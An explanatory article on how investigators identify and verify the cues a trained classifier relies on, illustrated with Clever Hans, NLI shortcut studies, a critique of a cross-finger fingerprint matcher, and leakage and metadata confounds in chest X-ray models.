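# Finding out which cues a trained classifier relies on, and checking them

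## What it means for a classifier to rely on a cue

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, X-rays or sentences, into a fixed set of classes. It computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers train a network on examples whose correct answers, called labels, they already know. They start with random weights and adjust them over many thousands of steps. Each step takes a small batch of examples, measures how far the network's scores are from the labels, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The developers then measure performance on examples they kept out of training.

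Training does not specify which properties of the input the network should use. Any property that helps reduce the error can shape the weights, even one that a person would think irrelevant, and the finished weights are only a long list of numbers. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) describes a network that was trained on 40,000 photographs of celebrities to detect lipstick and turned out to rely on pixels around the eyes. Presumably lipstick and eye make-up often appear together in such photographs, but that is a guess.

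A cue is a property of the input that a classifier may use to reach its output, whether or not anyone intended it to. A candidate cue is one that somebody has proposed but nobody has confirmed. Researchers more often write "feature", which *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) defines as a function that turns an input into a single number representing the presence or absence of some attribute.

### Measuring success with AUC

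Accuracy, the share of cases a classifier labels correctly, is misleading when one class is much more common than the other. If 95 of 100 scans are healthy, a classifier that labels every scan healthy is 95% accurate. Many studies therefore report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

Suppose a model gives three patients with a disease scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two patients without it scores of 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one, and the sick patient has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6. The AUC is the fraction of pairs in which the sick patient scores higher, which here is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half, so a model that gives everyone the same score gets 0.5, which is chance, and a perfect ranking gets 1. A high AUC on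 sound test data means that the model has picked up something in the inputs that is associated with the label, but it doesn't show what that something is.

### Prediction, sufficiency and reliance

People who say that a network "works by" some cue may mean one of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

The weakest claim is that the cue predicts the label. This is a fact about the data, and anyone can check it without a network. Paren, following earlier work, writes the predictivity of a feature *f* as

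α = P( y = sign f(x) ),

where the label *y* is +1 or −1. In words, α is the fraction of examples on which the cue and the label agree.

A cue is sufficient if a network given only that cue can do the task. Investigators check this with a retraining test, in which they remove everything else from the inputs, train a new network on what is left, and measure how well it does.

A particular trained network relies on a cue if its output changes when investigators change the cue and hold everything else as fixed as possible. This is a fixed-model test because they leave the network unchanged and alter only its inputs.

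A cue can predict the label and suffice for the task without the network relying on it. In an invented example, a museum trains a network on 10,000 photographs of two beetle species, 5,000 of each. The wing cases are green in 98% of the photographs of species A and brown in 98% of those of species B. The antennae are long in 96% of A and short in 96% of B. A curator proposes that the network relies on antenna length, which agrees with the label in 96% of the photographs. A new network, trained on crops that show only the antennae, reaches 96% accuracy. But tests on edited photographs show that the original network relies on colour, because shortening a long antenna does not change its output, while painting green wing cases brown flips it nearly every time.

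Ordinary test results would hardly have exposed the curator's mistake. If the exceptions to the two rules fall independently within each species, a network that uses colour alone picks the species indicated by antenna length on 94% of the photographs. Colour and antenna length indicate different species in only 584 of the 10,000.

Networks behave this way because, once colour has brought the error close to its minimum, little error remains to make the weights encode antenna length. Researchers call how easily a network can extract and use a cue its availability, and Paren notes that less available cues may go unlearned because easier ones are enough to reduce the error. In his experiments, each cue is the parity of a hidden half of a string of bits, meaning whether that half contains an odd or an even number of ones. Parity gets harder to learn as the string grows. He trained two kinds of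 network, a plain stack of layers and a transformer (the design behind current language models). When a 16-bit parity was the only cue, both learned it reliably from 8,000 examples. When he combined a perfectly predictive cue with five short cues that each agreed with the label only 60% of the time, both networks struggled to use the perfect cue once it reached ten bits, or fourteen bits if the weak cues were only two bits long. The extra bits also make the examples easier to memorise, so the weak cues may not be the whole cause.

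*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports the same tendency for images. Networks can favor a cue that is easy to extract over one that is more predictive, and so rely on the easy cue more than a statistically optimal classifier would. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) examines what happens to the neglected cue, using artificial images in which one property fully determined the label and a second was only correlated with it. The second property was generally no easier to read out of the trained network than out of an untrained one, and often harder, except at the highest correlation.

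### The same gap in real text classifiers

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true ("entailment"), false ("contradiction") or neither ("neutral"). In SNLI, a large dataset of such pairs, crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, and their word choice often gives evidence of the label. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained a language model, RoBERTa, on the hypotheses alone. It was right 70% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing, while a model given both sentences was right 91% of the time. Other researchers had doubted, because of such results, that the full model reasons from the premise at all.

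Srikanth and Rudinger tested the full model directly. They picked examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had got right, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise set in a lush green field, but follows from the premise when the setting is changed to the Sahara. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would repeat its old answer and get almost every edited pair wrong. The full model got 76% to 90% of the edited SNLI pairs right for five of the six label changes, and 42% for the sixth, from neutral to entailment.

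So the model does use the premise. It may also use the telltale wording, and on a small cluster of edited pairs from a related data set it stayed confident in the original answer. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) tested more tasks and data sets and found that models trained on whole inputs may still rely on the cue in the partial input, depending on the task and the data. A good hypothesis-only score is a reason to run a fixed-model test but can't replace it.

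A strong statistical association between a cue and a label does not show that a model relies on the cue. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for cues in MNLI, another inference dataset, and then tested whether two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, used them. One cue was the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Its odds ratio for contradiction was 10.01, meaning that the odds of that label were about ten times as high with the cue as without it. The test did not show that either model relied on it. Three other cues for contradiction changed BERT's output but barely affected RoBERTa's. Because both models had learned from the same dataset, studying the data alone could not have predicted that difference.

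Their work also shows a problem with the words "everything else" in the definition of reliance. In a side experiment on film reviews, where sentiment words predict the label very well, they used edits that remove a cue while preserving the label. They found no reliance by BERT on any of the 13 cues they could test. The edited reviews probably still expressed the same opinion in other words, so the result concerns particular words and doesn't show that the classifier ignores sentiment. As Ravuru and Srivastava concede, no edit holds every other property of a text constant, so a claim of reliance means little unless its author says what stayed fixed.

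### What may lie behind a surprising score

When a network does something its developers had thought impossible, such as telling a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, it may have found a real signal that nobody had noticed. It may equally have found one that specialists have known for decades and that the developers now describe in new words. The first possibility is the one that comes to mind with a fingerprint matcher whose reported cue is the orientation of the ridges.

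The cue may instead be a shortcut, which predicts the label in the data at hand but not in the situations the model is meant for. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a collection of celebrity photographs with very few blond men. A network that learns to detect blond hair from these pictures can use any sign that the person is a woman, and will then misclassify blond men. The cue may also be a recording artefact, a trace of how, where or by whom the data were collected, such as the make of a hospital's scanner. In leakage, information about the test answers reaches the model through the way the developers split or prepared the data, so the test accuracy overstates how well the model performs on new data.

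These explanations overlap. A scanner's trace is usually also a shortcut, because it stops predicting the label when the model moves to another hospital. A test of reliance cannot distinguish between the explanations, because a network that relies on the scanner passes it just as well as one that relies on the tumour.

### Clever Hans

The most famous investigation of this kind was of a horse named Hans. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited Hans, who answered questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping a hoof. A commission looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the experiments that explained the performance.

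Pfungst began by varying whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans gave the number on a card correctly 98% of the time when the questioner knew it, but only 8% of the time when the horse alone could see the card. For sums, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that nobody knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the total. The horse could not add, and must have been picking up something from the people around it.

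Tests with large blinders showed that Hans, the horse, relied on sight. He answered correctly in 6% of the 35 trials in which he could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could. An earlier set of blinders had been too small, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had looked around them. Hans answered correctly in 72% of those 39 trials. Anyone who counted them as "unseen", as von Osten did, would have concluded that Hans did not need to see the questioner.

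Pfungst then watched the questioners. Without knowing it, they bent forward slightly after asking, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly when the right number came, which stopped it. Observers with stopwatches found that the jerk mostly came before the horse drew back its foot, though the timing was harder to establish for von Osten, whose movements were the slightest. The decisive step was to produce the cue on purpose, so that, in Pfungst's words, "artificial synthesis became the test of the correctness of analytical observation". When Pfungst stooped, Hans tapped, whether or not he had been asked a question. When a man asked for 3 plus 4 but did not move until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14.

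Mr Schillings, who regularly questioned Hans, had earlier tried to disturb the horse with movements. When this failed, he decided that sight played no part. Pfungst found that upward head movements stopped the tapping but sideways ones had no effect. Schillings had made the wrong movements, so his failure ruled out only the ones he had tried.

Machine-learning researchers have borrowed the horse's name. Bender and colleagues use "Clever Hans predictor" for a model that does well on its developers' own validation data but fails under realistic conditions. Validation data from the same source as the training data usually contain the same misleading cue, much as the horse's usual questioners knew the answers. They argue that a model's size doesn't prevent this, since even very large models for tissue images, trained on broad collections, have picked up differences between scanners and between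 laboratories' ways of preparing samples.

### The order of an investigation

An investigator who wants to know what a trained classifier goes by has five jobs, and the order matters.

1. Check the accuracy. If leakage or a recording artefact produced the score, a search for a deeper cue is wasted effort.
2. Generate candidate cues, for instance by covering parts of the input, drawing heat maps, altering images, examining the network's internal activity or asking a language model for hypotheses.
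3. Confirm each candidate by changing it, with as little else as possible, and recording what the original network does. This is the counterpart of Pfungst's deliberate jerk of the head.
4. Test whether the finding is stable when the network, the data set or the group of people changes. The split between BERT and RoBERTa shows how soon it can fail.
5. Ask how reliable the method itself is. Researchers can build a cue into a model on purpose and count how often the method finds it.

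## The fingerprint matcher, from surprise to named cue

Standard fingerprint methods compare impressions of the same finger, so they cannot link two burglaries if the burglar left a thumbprint at one and an index fingerprint at the other, and the police have neither on file. Guo, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling intra-person fingerprint similarity via deep contrastive learning*, trained a neural network to make that link. Given prints from two different fingers, it predicts whether they belong to one person much better than chance. The team then named the orientation of the ridges, especially near the centre of the print, as a cue behind its success.

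Reviewers' resistance led the team to investigate what the network had picked up, according to *Automating Detective Work* in Communications of the ACM. The team included Gabe Guo, a Columbia University undergraduate with no background in forensics, and his supervisor, Hod Lipson. According to the university's press release, *AI Discovers That Not Every Fingerprint Is Unique* (Evarts, 2024), a forensics journal rejected the first version of their paper on the ground that every fingerprint is well known to be unique. After a second rejection, Lipson appealed and *Science Advances* accepted the paper.

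A fingerprint has structure at several scales. The coarsest is the general pattern of loops, whorls and arches. Examiners rely mostly on smaller features called minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or forks. Pores and ridge widths are finer still. Ridge orientation, the angle of the ridges at each point of the print, largely determines the general pattern. Two prints can have similar ridge orientations but quite different minutiae, so a person's fingers can be alike in this way without being harder for an examiner to tell apart.

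### How the matcher learned

The matcher uses ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers. It is called a twin network because it processes both prints with the same weights. Guo and colleagues removed the last layer, which would normally produce class scores, and kept the 512 numbers that feed into it. These numbers, scaled to form a vector of length 1, are the network's representation of a print. The matcher computes the squared distance between the two prints' vectors and classifies the prints as coming from the same person if that distance is below a threshold.

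Training has to bring the vectors of one person's fingers together and push those of different people apart. Each training example is a triplet: an anchor print *a*, a positive print *p* from the same person, and a negative print *n* from somebody else. The triplet loss, the error that training reduces, is

L(a, p, n) = max{ d(a, p) − d(a, n) + α, 0 },

where *d* is the distance between two vectors and α is a margin, here 0.2. If the same person's print lies 0.9 from the anchor and the stranger's lies 1.0 away, the loss is 0.9 − 1.0 + 0.2 = 0.1, and training adjusts the weights to widen the gap. Once the stranger's print is at least 0.2 further away than the same person's, the loss is zero and the triplet has no more effect.

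Using any property that the anchor shares with the positive print but not with the negative one will lower the loss, even if that property is a smear on the scanner's glass. The cues the matcher learns therefore depend on which prints go into the triplets.

The network was first trained on PrintsGAN, a collection of 525,000 artificial prints from 35,000 invented people, with 15 images of a single finger for each person. These images could only teach it to match a finger with itself. It then learned the real task from 53,315 prints of 927 people, taken from two collections by the US standards agency NIST (SD300 and SD302) and one from Buffalo (RidgeBase). The team used another 5,819 prints from 114 people to decide when to stop training. They also randomly flipped, rotated and blurred the training images and varied their brightness, which makes brightness a less dependable cue.

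### Ruling out the scanner

Guo and colleagues tested on 7,703 prints from 133 people: 20 from SD302, 90 from SD300 and 23 from a third NIST collection, SD301. Half of the test pairs were prints from the same person, and half were prints from two different people. The two prints in a pair always came from different fingers.

One person's ten fingers usually pass over the same scanner in the same few minutes, so a network could match people by recording artefacts such as dust, moisture or hand pressure. Guo and colleagues therefore required the two prints in every test pair, and the anchor and positive prints in training, to come from different recording events. They also took all three prints of each training triplet from one collection, because the network could otherwise have learned to identify another person's print by the background texture of a different data set.

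This control is better in some collections than in others. In SD302, a different event meant a different scanner. In SD300, which consists of scanned fingerprint cards, it meant a different type of impression, either rolled from one side of the nail to the other or pressed flat. A standard card has room for both types, and two impressions on one card would share the ink, the paper and probably the officer who took them. *Beyond minutiae*, which used prints from SD300, describes the two sets as taken from the same people at different times. How much that eases the worry depends on whether the interval was a minute or a year.

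SD301 was a stricter test because NIST had collected it in a separate experiment, a rehearsal for SD302, and the network had never trained on it. Guo and colleagues asked NIST whether anyone had taken part in both, and the project leader thought it highly unlikely. The researchers still ran NIST's own matching software over all ten fingers. They found one person who appeared in both collections under different numbers, and removed that person. One person in 24 would hardly have changed the score, but the researchers would have missed the overlap if they had relied on the project leader's answer.

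The similarity held in SD301, though less strongly than in the two collections that had also supplied training data. Scores usually drop on unfamiliar data, so the weaker result doesn't necessarily mean that an artefact had inflated the other two. Guo and colleagues call the result "very strong proof" that the similarity is "robust and universal". But it is based on 23 people from Maryland, where NIST had also collected SD302, and that sample is too narrow to show that the similarity is universal.

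They then trained the network again with equal numbers of every finger and without the artificial prints, and scored each combination of fingers separately. The network beat chance on every combination, including those across opposite hands. Scoring them separately also rules out the possibility that the network succeeded by recognising which fingers it had been given, because every pair in a combination consists of the same two types of finger, such as a right index and a left little finger.

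Other properties of a person, such as finger size, dry skin or ridges worn down by manual work, stay the same from one scanner to the next, so separating the recording events cannot remove them. Even so, the study is far more careful than some related ones. Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026) describes more than a dozen papers whose fingerprint images seem to have come without any blood type data.

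### What the 99.99% refers to

The paper's abstract claims "above 99.99% confidence" that one person's fingers are alike. The figure comes from a t test of whether the average distance between prints is smaller when they come from one person than when they come from two. It measures confidence that the averages differ, not how often the matcher is right. *Biometria pod lupą. AI obala mit unikalności odcisków palców*, a report by the Polish radio station RMF24, confuses the two and claims that the model can recognise with 99.99% certainty whether two prints belong to the same person.

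The matcher is much less accurate than that. Evarts reports 77% accuracy for a single pair, where guessing would give 50%, while Communications of the ACM attributes a figure of 85% to Guo. Neither account identifies the test set. Both figures are accuracies at one chosen threshold, not AUCs. The paper reports AUCs well above chance on all three test sets.

The 99.99% is doubtful even as a statement about averages. A t test divides the average difference by its standard error, which shrinks as the number of pairs grows, and it treats every pair as new evidence. But the SD302 test set holds 2,746 prints from 20 people. That is about 137 prints per person, so most of them are repeated images of the same 200 fingers. If one volunteer happens to have unusually similar fingers, every pair from that volunteer pushes the result the same way. A common correction replaces the number of pairs *n* with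 an effective number,

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of pairs per person and ρ is how strongly pairs from one person correlate.

In an invented example, 2,746 pairs come from 20 people, and the average difference is a tenth of a standard deviation. Treating every pair as independent gives t = 0.1 × √2746 ≈ 5.2, and chance alone would produce a value that large less than once in a million times. If ρ is 0.1, the 2,746 pairs carry about as much information as 188 independent ones, and t falls to about 1.4. Chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 9% of the time.

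The real difference must be much larger than in this example, since a difference that small would leave the matcher barely above 50%. The similarity also appeared in three test sets. The similarity is very probably real, but a trustworthy confidence figure would require a test that counts people instead of pairs.

### Training on parts of the print

To find the cue, Guo and colleagues converted the prints in SD302 into four kinds of map, each keeping some properties of a print and discarding others. For each kind, they trained new twin networks on about 28,000 maps from 160 people, then tested them on maps from 20 other people.

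| Input | What it keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | Everything | The baseline |
| Binarised image | Black-and-white ridges, without shading or background | Almost as good as the original |
| Orientation map | The direction of the ridges at each point | Almost as good as the binarised and original images |
| Density map | How closely the ridges are packed | Substantially worse than orientation |
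| Minutiae map | The points where ridges end or fork | Barely better than guessing |

All of these results passed the significance test, including the one for minutiae. With so many pairs, "statistically significant" separates very little from chance.

The binarised images are good evidence that the task doesn't require brightness or background noise. Guo and colleagues also rule out finger pressure, which goes too far, because pressing harder widens the ridges and enlarges the area of contact, and both effects remain visible in black and white. The rule about separate recording events is a better safeguard against reliance on pressure.

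A network retrained on ridge orientation alone does nearly as well as one trained on the whole print. This supports the paper's main claim about fingers, that orientation can account for most of the likeness between them. But because the test involved retraining, it does not show that the original network relies on orientation.

The distinction was missing from the publicity. Evarts quotes Guo as saying flatly that the AI "was not using 'minutiae'", which is a claim about the original network. Lipson was more careful when he told the BBC, "We don't know for sure how the AI does it", a remark repeated in CORDIS's *fingerprints may not be unique*. But he went on to say that it was clearly not using the traditional markers, and the maps cannot establish that either.

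The minutiae result is the shakiest of the four. When a network fails on part of the input, the information may be missing, or the network may have had too little data to learn to extract it, as happened to Paren's networks with the longer parities. ResNet-18 was designed for photographs, which have texture nearly everywhere, whereas a minutiae map is almost empty, with scattered marks. The new networks were also trained without the artificial prints. Converting all 525,000 would have taken too much computing, and training on the originals would have favoured whichever maps looked most like whole prints. Every map faced the same handicap, but it probably hurt the sparsest maps most.

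Gold and Cuellar (2024), in *How Often are Fingerprints Repeated in the Population?*, doubt that any leading algorithm could match prints accurately from the locations of minutiae alone. Conventional matchers also record the direction of the ridge at each minutia, which a map of locations leaves out. Gold and Cuellar also call it simplistic to test the features one at a time, since orientation and minutiae may work together.

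Training the same network on the same minutiae maps to match two impressions of a single finger would test whether it can use minutiae in this form, since they are known to be enough for that task. If it failed at that too, its failure across fingers would mean very little. Guo and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for their result: minutiae are peculiar to one finger and so are unlikely to recur on another. They may well be right, but the near-chance score is weak support for this explanation.

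The original matcher still needs a fixed-model test. Software that generates artificial fingerprints can set the ridge flow first and add the detail afterwards, so it could produce prints with the same orientation but different minutiae. If the matcher relies on orientation, replacing the minutiae should barely change a print's vector, while bending the ridges should change it a lot.

### Pictures from inside the matcher

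Guo and colleagues examined a trained matcher directly in two ways. First, they visualised its filters, the small units that respond to particular patterns in an image. They adjusted an image step by step until a chosen filter responded as strongly as possible, and did this for the first 16 filters in each of three layers. The resulting images showed simple ridges for the early layer, ridges running in several directions for the middle layer, and shapes resembling pieces of a fingerprint for the last. The ridges were all about the same shade of grey, so the team concluded that brightness played no part.

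These pictures are weak evidence for any particular cue. The last of the three layers has 512 filters, so 16 of them are about 3%. More importantly, a network trained only on fingerprints will probably develop filters that look like ridges, whichever property decides its answers. The interpretation also depends a lot on the viewer. In the 2024 paper, pictures of this kind helped to make the case for orientation. *Bi-Encoder Contrastive Learning for Fingerprint and Iris Biometrics* (Lis et al., 2025), a follow-up from Lipson's group, used the same visualisation software on another cross-finger matcher and described its deep layers as focusing on "minutiae-like patterns", with ridges that fork.

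The other method was Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the image regions that contributed most to an output. The maps highlighted places where the ridges change direction rapidly, such as deltas, the roughly triangular spots where ridges from three directions meet. This agrees with the success of the orientation maps, which preserve such places. But a heat map marks only a location, where the print has a ridge direction, a curvature, a spacing and usually some minutiae, so a matcher that relied on the minutiae around a delta could produce the same map. Deltas also fit awkwardly with the "centre of the fingerprint" in the press accounts, because they tend to lie towards the side or the base of the pattern.

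### Training on one group and testing on another

Guo and colleagues also trained matchers on only men or only women, and tested each on both sexes. They did the same with white people and people of colour. The groups were small, with 54 people of each sex for training and 8 for testing, so the team reshuffled them five times until 40 men and 40 women had been tested. For race, they tested 35 people in each group.

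Matchers trained on everybody did best, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that the similarity is largely common to all groups. But if the combined training set pooled the two groups, it also had twice as many people in it, and that alone would raise the score. Some matchers did slightly better on the group they had trained on, and the paper suggests that a small part of the similarity may be specific to one group. With 8 test subjects at a time, such slight differences could easily be noise. The paper also warns that police use could lead to false investigations of some groups more often than others.

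The experiment helps rule out sex as a cue, though it doesn't identify which cues the matcher uses. In mixed data, two prints from one person always come from the same sex, while prints from two strangers often don't, so a matcher could gain some accuracy just by telling men's fingers from women's. Testing within a single sex removes that advantage. Guo and colleagues describe only slight differences between the runs, so sex is unlikely to account for much of the result.

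### What specialists already knew

Christophe Champod, a professor of forensic science in Lausanne, thought the network had found nothing new. In KSL's *Are fingerprints unique?* he calls the study "a tempest in a teacup" and says examiners have known since the days of manual fingerprinting that these shapes correlate between a person's fingers. He told Duboust, in *Could AI improve forensics by finding similarities in fingerprints?*, that by this he meant the general patterns, the loops and whorls. Guo replied that nobody had systematically measured or used the similarity to this degree, and that his team was the first to attribute it explicitly to ridge orientation at the centre. He also complained, in Live Science's *Forensic scientists have a new fingerprint-matching tool in their arsenal*, that forensic experts had gone from calling the result impossible to saying they had known it all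 along. But an anonymous reviewer made the first claim and Champod made the second, so the two may simply disagree.

Champod and Guo can both be right, since a correlation may be familiar before anyone has measured it. We still don't know how much the network adds to the familiar part. A person whose left index finger has a whorl is more likely than a randomly chosen person to have whorls on other fingers, and an orientation map readily shows whether a print has a whorl. Guo and colleagues answer that pattern type cannot be the whole explanation, because the matcher correctly paired many prints of different types. Those pairs show that the matcher uses more than pattern type, but not how much of the score comes from type. A simple baseline given only the pattern types of two prints would measure that share. If its AUC came close to the network's, Champod's description would be the better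 one.

Arun Ross, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, objected in Communications of the ACM that the right choice of features can make anyone's prints look alike, even those of strangers on opposite sides of the world. That is true, but the study measured whether one person's fingers are more alike than strangers' fingers, so a similarity that everyone shares would not help the matcher.

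Several critics were objecting to a larger claim, that fingerprints are not unique. Simon Cole, who studies the history of fingerprinting at the University of California, Irvine, pointed out in KSL's article that similarities between prints do not refute the belief that no two are exactly alike. Gold and Cuellar make the inference he warns against when they cite the 2024 paper as evidence that prints from two fingers "can indeed be the same", a claim that nothing in its experiments supports.

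The practical value is also disputed. The paper estimates from a simulation with SD302 test prints that the matcher could narrow a list of 1,000 suspects to about 40 likelier ones. Cole expects few occasions to use it, because police routinely record all ten fingers. Champod noted that the team had not tested the partial and distorted traces typical of crime scenes, and Guo conceded that smudged prints could be a problem. The paper names four of its authors as inventors on a patent application for cross-finger matching, although Evarts's release reports no conflicts of interest.

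### The follow-up with 274 people

In 2025, So and colleagues repeated the fingerprint experiment on data from West Virginia University and Clarkson University, with about 100,000 fingerprint images and 7,000 iris images from 274 people. They kept 10% of the people, about 27, for testing. Their networks again matched different fingers of one person better than chance, though with a lower AUC than the best in the 2024 paper. The researchers attributed the lower AUC to having about a third as many people, less pre-training and different networks. A transformer did better than ResNet-50, a larger relative of the original network, so the effect does not depend on one design.

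The same study tested whether a person's left and right irises resemble each other, which specialists had generally denied. Matching them reached an AUC of 0.91. Matching an iris to a fingerprint barely beat chance.

So and colleagues split the data by person, but they describe no rule requiring the two images in a pair to come from different recording events. For irises, they used every left–right combination from the same person, which would include any photographs taken in one sitting under the same light. The iris-to-fingerprint task is the only one in which the two images cannot share a sensor, and it nearly failed. Irises and fingerprints may have little in common, but a recording artefact in the other two tasks would produce the same results.

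Lipson and Judah Goldfeder co-wrote both papers, so the 2025 study is not an independent replication, and none seems to have appeared since. The code for the 2024 matcher is public and NIST supplies its three collections on request, so another team could repeat the experiment and run the missing test on the original network.

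## Checking the surprising accuracy before looking for a cue

Guo and colleagues separated recording events and removed a person who appeared in two fingerprint collections before they investigated what their matcher had learned. Most such checks take little effort. The best-documented failures come from medical imaging.

### Splits, duplicates and answers inside the input

If developers split their data at random by image, and each person has several images, most test images show someone who also appears in the training set. Suppose a patient has three X-rays and a quarter of all X-rays go into the test set. For any test image of that patient, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set is 1 − (1/4)², or about 94%. The network can then recognise the patient, perhaps from a pacemaker or an old rib fracture, and repeat the label it learned.

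Splitting the data by person rules out this leakage. If the score falls sharply after the developers re-split the data this way, much of the original score came from leakage. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) split by patient in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. One archive they used had 112,120 chest X-rays from only 30,805 patients, and they kept all of a patient's images on the same side of the split.

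A split by person works only if the records identify people correctly, so investigators also search for duplicates. They can find exact copies by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from each file, and near copies by comparing a network's representations of the images. They then remove test items that match a training item and measure the score again. Both searches miss some repetition. *Waterbirds*, for example, is a collection of artificial pictures made by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of land or water. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes a version with 10,000 training and 1,000 test images in which some cut-outs appear in both sets because there are too few different waterbirds. Two pictures of the same bird on different backgrounds may share only a small part of their pixels.

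Sometimes the input contains the answer. *MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit of medical questions about images, lists captions that disclose the diagnosis, labels that name the organ in question, and watermarks that reveal the source. It also lists file names, which developers easily overlook because they look at the picture and not at everything their software sends with it.

### Predicting the label from metadata alone

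Metadata are records of how an image was taken, such as the site, device, date and operator. Investigators get a baseline by training a simple model on the metadata alone, then compare its AUC with the image model's. If the site predicts the label, an image model that can detect the site may be using it.

Suppose an image model has an AUC of 0.92 on patients from two clinics. Clinic A supplies a fraction *p* of the sick patients and 1 − *p* of the healthy ones, and clinic B supplies the rest. The baseline ranks everyone from A above everyone from B. It gets a pair right when the sick patient is from A and the healthy one from B, which happens in p² of pairs, and it ties when both come from the same clinic, which happens in 2p(1 − p). Since a tie counts as half,

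AUC = p² + p(1 − p) = p.

If the baseline reaches 0.60, then in 48% of the pairs both images come from the same clinic, so knowing the clinic doesn't help rank them. Even if the image model ranked all the other pairs correctly, it would need an AUC of at least (0.92 − 0.52)/0.48 = 0.83 within the clinics to reach 0.92 overall, so it must be using something besides the clinic.

If the baseline reaches 0.90, only 18% of the pairs have both members from the same clinic. A model that recognises the clinic and ranks by it gets 81% of all pairs right, and then needs an AUC of only 0.61 within the clinics to reach 0.92. A model that scores 0.92 could therefore be nearly useless at detecting the disease, or it could be a good model that ignores the clinic. The developers can't tell which from the small gap between 0.90 and 0.92, so they should calculate the AUC within each clinic. Even a baseline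 as low as 0.60 rules out only the recorded fields as an explanation for the model's accuracy.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect signs of pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images showed them, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals combined. Using only each patient's hospital, and no X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861. When each hospital was tested separately, the network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as for networks trained on one hospital alone.

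In about three-quarters of the test pairs, the patient with pneumonia was from Mount Sinai and the patient without it was from the NIH. The network must have ranked about 98% of those pairs correctly for the overall AUC to reach 0.931, a much higher share than within either hospital. Mount Sinai's cases might have been more obvious, since most of its X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. To test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, the team assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. They trained a network on each group and also tested it on X-rays from Indiana.

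| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital predicted the label more strongly, the network did better on the hospitals it had trained on and worse in Indiana. This held whichever hospital had more pneumonia, so more obvious cases at Mount Sinai cannot be the whole explanation. The pattern is clear, although the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays from there showed pneumonia.

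The problem can also occur within a single hospital. Zech and colleagues trained another network to distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays, and it made no errors on the test set. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41% against 33%). Only afterwards did they discover that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency images had inverted colours.

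A metadata field is dangerous only if it both predicts the label and can be detected in the input. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, an audit that scores each field on these two properties, called utility and detectability, before anyone trains a diagnostic model. In 25,331 images of malignant and benign skin lesions, the fields that scored highest on the two together were the year and the image's original height and width. Height had a utility of 0.050 and a detectability of 0.887, compared with 0.035 and 0.112 for the patient's age. Skin colour was moderately detectable but had no utility.

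Drenkow and colleagues had resized and cropped every image to the same format, so a trace of the original height must have survived. Height may indicate which camera or clinic an image came from. For example, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* uses two skin-lesion collections, one with images of 600 × 450 pixels and the other with images of 1024 × 1024 pixels. Drenkow and colleagues estimate that a model that fully exploited such a field could lose about 0.2 in AUC once the association disappeared. That is a worst case, and the audit cannot show that any particular model relies on the field.

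The same audit of intensive-care records found that many of the most detectable candidates were gaps in the data, such as an absent temperature reading. These gaps can be informative because doctors choose which measurements to take.

### Testing the background

Some parts of an image should contain no information about the label. Investigators can crop an X-ray to its corners, or blank out the body, and train a new network on what remains. Its AUC should be close to 0.5. If it is well above that, borders, lettering or exposure predict the label, although the original network may not use them.

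Zech and colleagues ran a similar check for the hospital, dividing the last layer of their hospital-detecting network into a grid of 49 cells and calculating how strongly each cell indicated the source. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 cells per image each identified the NIH with at least 95% certainty. The corners were especially informative, because technicians place a metal token there to mark the patient's left or right side. Many other cells also identified the hospital, which suggests that cropping out the tokens would not have been enough. But each cell draws on a wide area of the image, so some may have been picking up a token elsewhere. Cropping the images before training avoids that ambiguity.

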